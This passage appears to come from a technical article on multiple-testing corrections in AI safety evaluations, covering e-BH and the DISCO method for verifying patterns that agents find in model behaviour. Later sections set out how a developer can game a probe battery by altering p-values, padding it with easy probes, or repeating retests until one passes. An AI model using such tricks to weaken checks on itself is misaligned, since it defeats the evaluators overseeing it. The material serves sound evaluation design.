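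Safety probes would often violate the third assumption, because a model well within tolerance produces p-values larger than uniform ones. An appendix covers this case with the limit α + K̄/(upper limit), but for 30 hypotheses and an upper limit of 50, that gives 65%, which is too high to be useful. An evaluator could get a lower limit because larger p-values make accounts smaller, so the simulated Q is still an upper bound. With two bins, M is also at most 1, so the 12% limit above would rise only to about 13%.

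The second theorem uses what happened in a particular run and often gives a tighter bound on the FDR. It concerns runs in which no false pattern reached the upper limit, so any hypothesis that did reach it is real and can't add to the FDR. Suppose the agent tests 20 hypotheses, five reach the upper limit, and a false pattern with the history of any of the other 15 would have an average account of 0.8. E-BH at level α then has an FDR of at most α × 15 × 0.8/20, or 0.6α. To hold the FDR to 10%, the evaluator can run e-BH at 10%/0.6, or about 17%, which lowers every threshold by 40%.

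Nobody can check whether a particular run meets the condition, but the chance that it doesn't is at most the expected number of hypotheses tested times Q. In the experiments, this product averaged about 3%, with a maximum of 6.1%, so the guarantee applied with a probability of about 97%. If every discovery in the remaining 3% of runs were false, the overall FDR could be about 13% rather than 10%. Madras and colleagues also offer a stricter version that holds the overall FDR to 10% by subtracting the 3% from the target before adjusting the level.

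### How many patterns DISCO verified

DISCO's closest rival is BUW-EBH, which Madras and colleagues built from existing methods. It also tests hypotheses in batches and keeps an account for each, and its selector has access to everything. Its final e-BH step uses the largest number of hypotheses that the budget allows, such as 30 for word count. The sequential part comes from a 2021 framework by Xu, Wang and Ramdas for bandit problems, in which an analyst divides a limited number of trials among many options. Their framework allows any rule for choosing the next option and for stopping.

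Madras and colleagues first compared the two methods on simulated behaviours, where they knew which hypotheses were true. Each method had 200 trials to tune its settings and then 1,000 runs with a new random seed. DISCO and BUW-EBH both kept the FDR below targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. DISCO found a larger share of the behaviours, and it found more with the second theorem than with the first. All the shares were low because real behaviours were rare in the simulation.

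They also tried plain type I error control, which reports a hypothesis as soon as its account reaches 1/α, without correcting for the number of hypotheses. This method found the most behaviours but exceeded the target FDR.

The table gives the results for real models at a target of 10%. "Verified" is the average number of discoveries per run that passed verification, and the FDR is Storey's estimate.

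| Method | Text: verified | Text: FDR | Images: verified | Images: FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1.04 | 93% | 3.63 | 67% |
| Uniform probing | 1.26 | 70% | 1.98 | 67% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 2.19 | 63% | 2.62 | 59% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 3.14 | 45% | 3.65 | 51% |
| Investigator agent | 4.01 | 27% | 3.53 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.03 | 2% | 2.38 | 10% |
| BUW-EBH | 4.39 | 1% | 4.11 | 0% |
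| DISCO | 7.11 | 0% | 6.92 | 1% |
| Type I error control | 7.86 | 1% | 5.92 | 1% |

DISCO verified 62% more patterns than BUW-EBH on text and 68% more on images. It was ahead in all seven settings, though only by 1.05 to 1.00 on symmetry. The five methods without accounts could report only a limited number of patterns, so their counts are less comparable.

Type I error control did better than DISCO on text and had a similarly low FDR, although it doesn't guarantee one. Its FDR was probably low because many of the patterns the agents proposed were real. At a target of 10%, this method gives each false pattern up to a 10% chance of being reported. If an agent tested 30 patterns on a model with none of the behaviours it was looking for, it could report an average of three, all of them false. A safety team testing a well-behaved model is closer to that situation than to these experiments.

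DISCO's FDR was far below the 10% target. Lowering the target to 2.5% reduced the number of verified patterns from 7.11 to 6.56 on text and from 6.92 to 6.65 on images, so a strict target loses few patterns on tasks like these.

The DISCO figures average two versions, one of which used the three bins. In the other, the selector could see the exact account values and also summaries of the target's responses. The second theorem still applies to this version, but it has to use each surviving account's actual value instead of a simulated average. With 20 hypotheses, a single surviving account with a value of 45 raises the FDR limit to more than twice α, so e-BH would have to run at a much lower level.

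At the 10% target, the three-bin version verified more patterns than the version that sees everything in all seven settings. The gap was largest on hedging, where the three-bin version verified 16.6 patterns per run and the other verified 6.8. Madras and colleagues say, however, that seeing everything sometimes helps.

### From cat colours to harmful behaviour

The verified patterns are mostly harmless. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image drew orange cats more often when the prompt described a gentle cat than when it described an aggressive one. It also drew people as right-handed more often when they were playing sports than when they were doing everyday tasks such as writing. None of the five tasks involved harmful responses.

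Harmful responses are usually much rarer than the behaviours in these tasks, whose baseline rates were between 10% and 90%. Suppose DISCO tested for harmful responses with a tolerance of 2%, batches of 30 queries and κ at 0.5. If a pattern produced three harmful responses in every batch, a rate of 10%, its account would reach only 39 after the maximum of three batches, short of the upper limit of 50.

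Larger batches would help. With 200 queries per batch, a pattern with a 6% rate would typically pass 50 after two batches, as probe B does in the example. But the largest budget in these experiments, 900 queries, would then cover only two such patterns.

Harm is also harder to score. Simple programs counted the words and hedging phrases and compared the two halves of each mirrored pattern, so judge errors were a small problem on those tasks. But a biased judge of harm could keep increasing the account of a false pattern. Verification might not reveal the bias, because Madras and colleagues used the same models to discover and verify patterns.

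A discovery may depend on how the queries were written. A model writes each batch of 20 to 50 queries in one call, so the queries in a batch may share a style, as prompts built from one template do. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for queries generated in another way, and leave that question to future work.

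## How a correction can be broken or gamed

The guarantees in the previous sections hold only if nobody alters the p-values between running the tests and applying the correction. They also don't restrict which probes are run, so anyone with a stake in the result can choose probes to influence it.

### Changing a few p-values

BH ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a higher threshold for each successive rank, so each small p-value makes it easier for others to be flagged. Suppose seven of eight probes have p-values of 0.045 and the eighth has 0.30. BH at 5% flags nothing, because 0.045 is above the seventh threshold of 0.04375 and 0.30 is above the eighth threshold of 0.05. If someone lowers the 0.30 to 0.04, all eight p-values are below the eighth threshold, and BH flags all eight probes.

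The same thing happens in reverse. In the running example, raising the p-values of A and B above 0.05 also removes E from the list. E then has the third-smallest p-value, 0.020, which is above the third threshold of 0.01875.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) studies an adversary who wants to fill the list with false rejections. The adversary sees the p-values before the analyst does, knows which null hypotheses are true, and can change up to c of the p-values. In the main attack, the adversary makes c true nulls look significant. The FDR then rises by the average of c/R, where R is the number of rejections after the change. Runs with fewer than c true nulls above the FDR limit count as zero in this average, because the adversary changes nothing in them. The other false rejections still make up their usual share of the list on average,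 and the altered ones add to that share.

The damage therefore depends on how many real effects BH finds. If 100 real effects all have p-values close to zero, the rise is at most c/(c + 100), which is one percentage point for one changed p-value and nine points for ten. If the real effects are so weak that their p-values look like those of true nulls, BH usually rejects nothing, and an altered p-value makes up the whole list. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the rise that covers this case. For a large number of tests and an FDR limit of α, it comes to about (1 − α) × e^(−cα). With one changed p-value, that is 81 points at a limit of 10% and 90 points at 5%, so a stricter limit makes the attack more effective. (The printed formula lacks an exponent in one term and gives 77 points at 10%.)

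The simulation included 1,000 tests, 900 of them true nulls, with an FDR limit of 10%. Without the attack, the FDR was 9%. The table shows the FDR after the attack, by how many standard errors the real effects were above the null value.

| P-values changed | 0 standard errors | 1 standard error | 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 81% | 26% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
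| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

In the eight-probe battery, a harmful rate of 4% is about two standard errors above the tolerance, so the last column is closest to a red team's situation. Even in that column, changing ten of the 1,000 p-values quadruples the FDR.

They also attacked a fraud detector that applies BH to conformal p-values. Each test set contained 900 genuine card payments and 100 fraudulent ones, and the FDR limit was again 10%. Changing one p-value raised the average share of false alarms from 9% to 10%, changing ten raised it to 23%, and changing 20 raised it to 31%.

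### Whether Bonferroni is safer

Under Bonferroni, changing one probe's p-value can't change the result of any other probe, because the threshold doesn't depend on the other results. Chen and colleagues extend their warning to other step-up procedures, which search from the largest p-value as BH does, but Bonferroni is not one of them.

However, the chain reaction causes only part of the damage. In the simulation with effects of two standard errors, changing ten p-values added 17 rejections on average, and most of those were the altered tests. Bonferroni would reject the altered tests too, and a single one is enough to break its guarantee of no false flags. Its FDR would also rise more than BH's, because it detects fewer real effects, so each false rejection makes up a larger share of the total. In the same simulation, one changed p-value would raise Bonferroni's FDR to about 24%, compared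 with 14% for BH.

Protection has to come earlier, when the evaluator collects the evidence. *CADS* (2026), a study of language models that propose biological experiments, caps how much any one measurement can add to the evidence. Under six kinds of corrupted measurement, the FDR stayed below 1% against a limit of 10%, though corruption in both directions reduced power by 15 percentage points. The proof requires a limit on the chance of corruption at each step, given everything that came before. When the researchers broke this condition by corrupting either a whole campaign or none of it, the FDR rose to 4.7%, which is still within the limit, but the proof no longer guaranteed it. A judge with a constant bias would break the condition in the same way, by corrupting the whole campaign. *On the Robustness of Bandit Multiple Testing* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) offers FDR control when an adversary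 can corrupt at most a fixed fraction of the data.

### Padding and diluting the family

A developer can add probes to the battery to change the list of flags without changing any existing score. Suppose the developer adds 92 probes, all with p-values above 0.05. This is easy to arrange, because if the model's harmful rate on each new probe is 1%, all 92 p-values will exceed 0.05 in about nine evaluations out of ten.

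BH now divides by 100 instead of eight. C's p-value of 0.0025 is above the new third threshold of 0.0015, and BH flags only A and B. The evidence against C, D and E has not changed. Five extra probes would have been enough to remove E from the flagged list, and 19 would have been enough to remove D as well.

Adding probes that are certain to fail has the opposite effect. With 20 of them, F has the 26th-smallest p-value out of 28, and its threshold rises from 0.0375 to 0.046. F still just misses, at 0.049, and flagging it would take about 150 such probes. These are the flags among the original eight:

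| Battery | BH | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight | A to E | A to D | A to C |
| With 92 probes that pass | A, B | A | A |
| With 20 probes certain to fail | A to E | A to D | A, B |

Adding easy probes weakens all three procedures, while adding probes the model is certain to fail loosens only BH. Holm's thresholds for the original probes stay the same because it removes each flagged probe from the count.

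Dilution doesn't violate BH's guarantee, which holds whatever the p-values of the real failures are. *Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2015) bounds a variant of the FDR even when an adversary sets those p-values. But BH's guarantee covers the whole list, and the certain failures use up very little of the permitted error. Suppose the original eight probes are all exactly at tolerance, with independent, continuous p-values. BH has at most a 5% chance of flagging any of them when they are tested alone, but at least a 26% chance when they are tested alongside 20 certain failures.

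*Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* (Hupé, 2015) describes how this can happen by accident in brain imaging. People with synaesthesia, who may see colours when they read letters, might blink more often after certain stimuli, and blinking activates much of the visual cortex. The resulting differences in brain activity are real but irrelevant, and they make it easier for an FDR procedure to detect the effect the researcher hoped for. Padding can be accidental too. *Noisy Hypotheses in the Age of Discovery Science* (2016) warns that if some laboratories test hypotheses more or less at random, their p-values act as noise and may make real effects impossible to separate from false ones.

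When tests are used to flag failures, a stricter correction favours the developer because it makes real failures more likely to be missed. A company can add a hundred easy probes and describe its evaluation as broader and more rigorous, even though the added probes reduce the chance of catching any one failure.

In certification, the same easy probes are certain rejections, so they help the developer by loosening BH's thresholds. If seven of eight probes have no chance of a certificate, the eighth needs a p-value of at most 0.00625. Adding 92 easy probes to the family raises that limit to 0.0465. Holm would still require 0.00625, which is another reason to control the FWER for certificates.

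### What the remedies achieve

An evaluator can fix the family of tests before the run, as drug trials do. TGA's *multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), a guideline from Australia's drug regulator, says multiplicity is not a problem when researchers define the primary variables in advance and treat all secondary ones as only supportive. Preregistration stops a developer from adding probes after seeing the results, but a developer who has already tested the model internally knows plenty of probes that the model will pass and can register all of them.

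The evaluator can close most of this gap by also fixing each part of the battery's share of the error level. Suppose the eight core probes get 4% and all other probes share 1%, with BH run separately on each part. The core list is still A to E, no matter how many probes the developer adds to the other part. The FDR of the combined list is at most 5%, because its share of false positives can't exceed the sum of the shares in the two separate lists.

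Hupé's more basic objection to preregistration is that two researchers with identical data can reach different conclusions because they announced different families of tests. The one who added useful control tests may lose a significant result because the larger family requires a stricter correction. Counting every test that someone could have run doesn't solve this, since that number may be infinite. Fixing the family makes the error rate well defined, but researchers still have to justify which tests they include.

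Publishing every probe with its unadjusted p-value would let readers choose which probes to correct as a family. A reader who thinks the 92 extra probes are padding can drop them and run the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure on the other eight. But readers can also choose the family after seeing the results, and a critic who keeps only the probes with the worst results can make chance failures look significant.

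*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2012) uses closed testing to protect against this kind of selection. The reader can pick any set of results, and the method gives an upper limit on the number of false rejections in it. These limits hold for all possible sets at once. For the six probes with p-values below 0.05, the Bonferroni version gives 95% confidence that at most two are false rejections. The method doesn't protect against padding the family, though. If the family includes the 92 easy probes, the limit rises to five of the six.

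Testing each severity level as a separate family would limit the damage. Suppose again that B, D, G and H concern weapons. If the evaluator runs BH on those four alone, it flags B and D, however many insult probes a developer adds. Pooling families causes problems even when nobody is cheating. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) warns that real effects may stay hidden in families that have many of them, while families of mostly true nulls produce too many false discoveries.

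Correcting within each family separately weakens the guarantee for the battery as a whole. *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (2015) concludes that controlling the FDR this way leaves the overall FDR uncontrolled and allows a large number of false discoveries. Whoever defines the families can also manipulate how many there are. If every probe is its own family, no correction is applied. In flagging, that would work against the developer, but in certification the developer would need only 149 clean prompts for each of the eight probes instead of 252.

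If an outside party chooses the probes, the developer can't pad the list, but outsiders have interests too. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may prefer a long, easy list, and a competitor may prefer one full of known failures. Even a neutral outsider can dilute the battery by adding probes without a good reason for each. Outsiders also know less than the developer about where the model is weak. The most robust arrangement would probably combine several of these remedies, with an outsider picking a short core list, giving it its own share of the error level before the run, and publishing every p-value afterwards.

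### The case for not correcting

If a flag only triggers a short retest, the evaluator may not need a correction. Suppose a battery has a hundred probes, all exactly at tolerance, and the evaluator uses 200 new prompts to retest every probe whose p-value is at most 0.05. About five probes will need a retest, which adds about 5% to the amount of testing. Only 0.24% of probes at tolerance would fail both rounds, so a person would review a false flag about once every four evaluations.

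Requiring a flag in both rounds catches more real failures than Bonferroni does. A probe with a true failure rate of 4% has a 55% chance of being flagged in each round and a 30% chance in both, compared with 6% under Bonferroni. But this approach protects less against false flags, with up to a 22% chance that at least one survives both rounds.

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that a correction is necessary only for a claim about the joint null hypothesis, such as "this model is within tolerance on all eight probes". A claim about one probe has its own error rate, which the other seven tests don't affect. The paper defends this position against Goeman, who it says confuses the interchangeable parts of a joint hypothesis with separate hypotheses that matter in their own right.

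This argument is sound for a team that looks at each probe separately and acts on every result, but it is less helpful to someone who sees only the flags. If a hundred probes are all at tolerance, each test has an error rate of 5%, yet every flag is false. If any single flag blocks the release, the decision depends on a joint claim about all the probes, so the evaluator should correct for multiple testing even by the paper's own reasoning.

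A practical argument for correction is that uncorrected tests produce enough false flags to exhaust reviewers. With twelve releases a year and a hundred probes on which the model's harmful rate is exactly at the 2% tolerance, reviewers would face about 59 false flags annually. They might start to dismiss flags without reading them and miss real failures. But if the harmful rate on those probes is 1%, the number falls to about one a year. This argument therefore matters most when many probes are close to tolerance, or when a retest requires experts instead of an automatic run.

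A developer can also game the retests by repeating them until one comes back clean. If one clean retest is enough to clear a flag, a probe with a true rate of 4% has a 45% chance of being cleared in one try and a 70% chance in two. The evaluator should therefore fix the number of retests in advance, or keep a betting account for each probe so that the evidence from the first round still counts.
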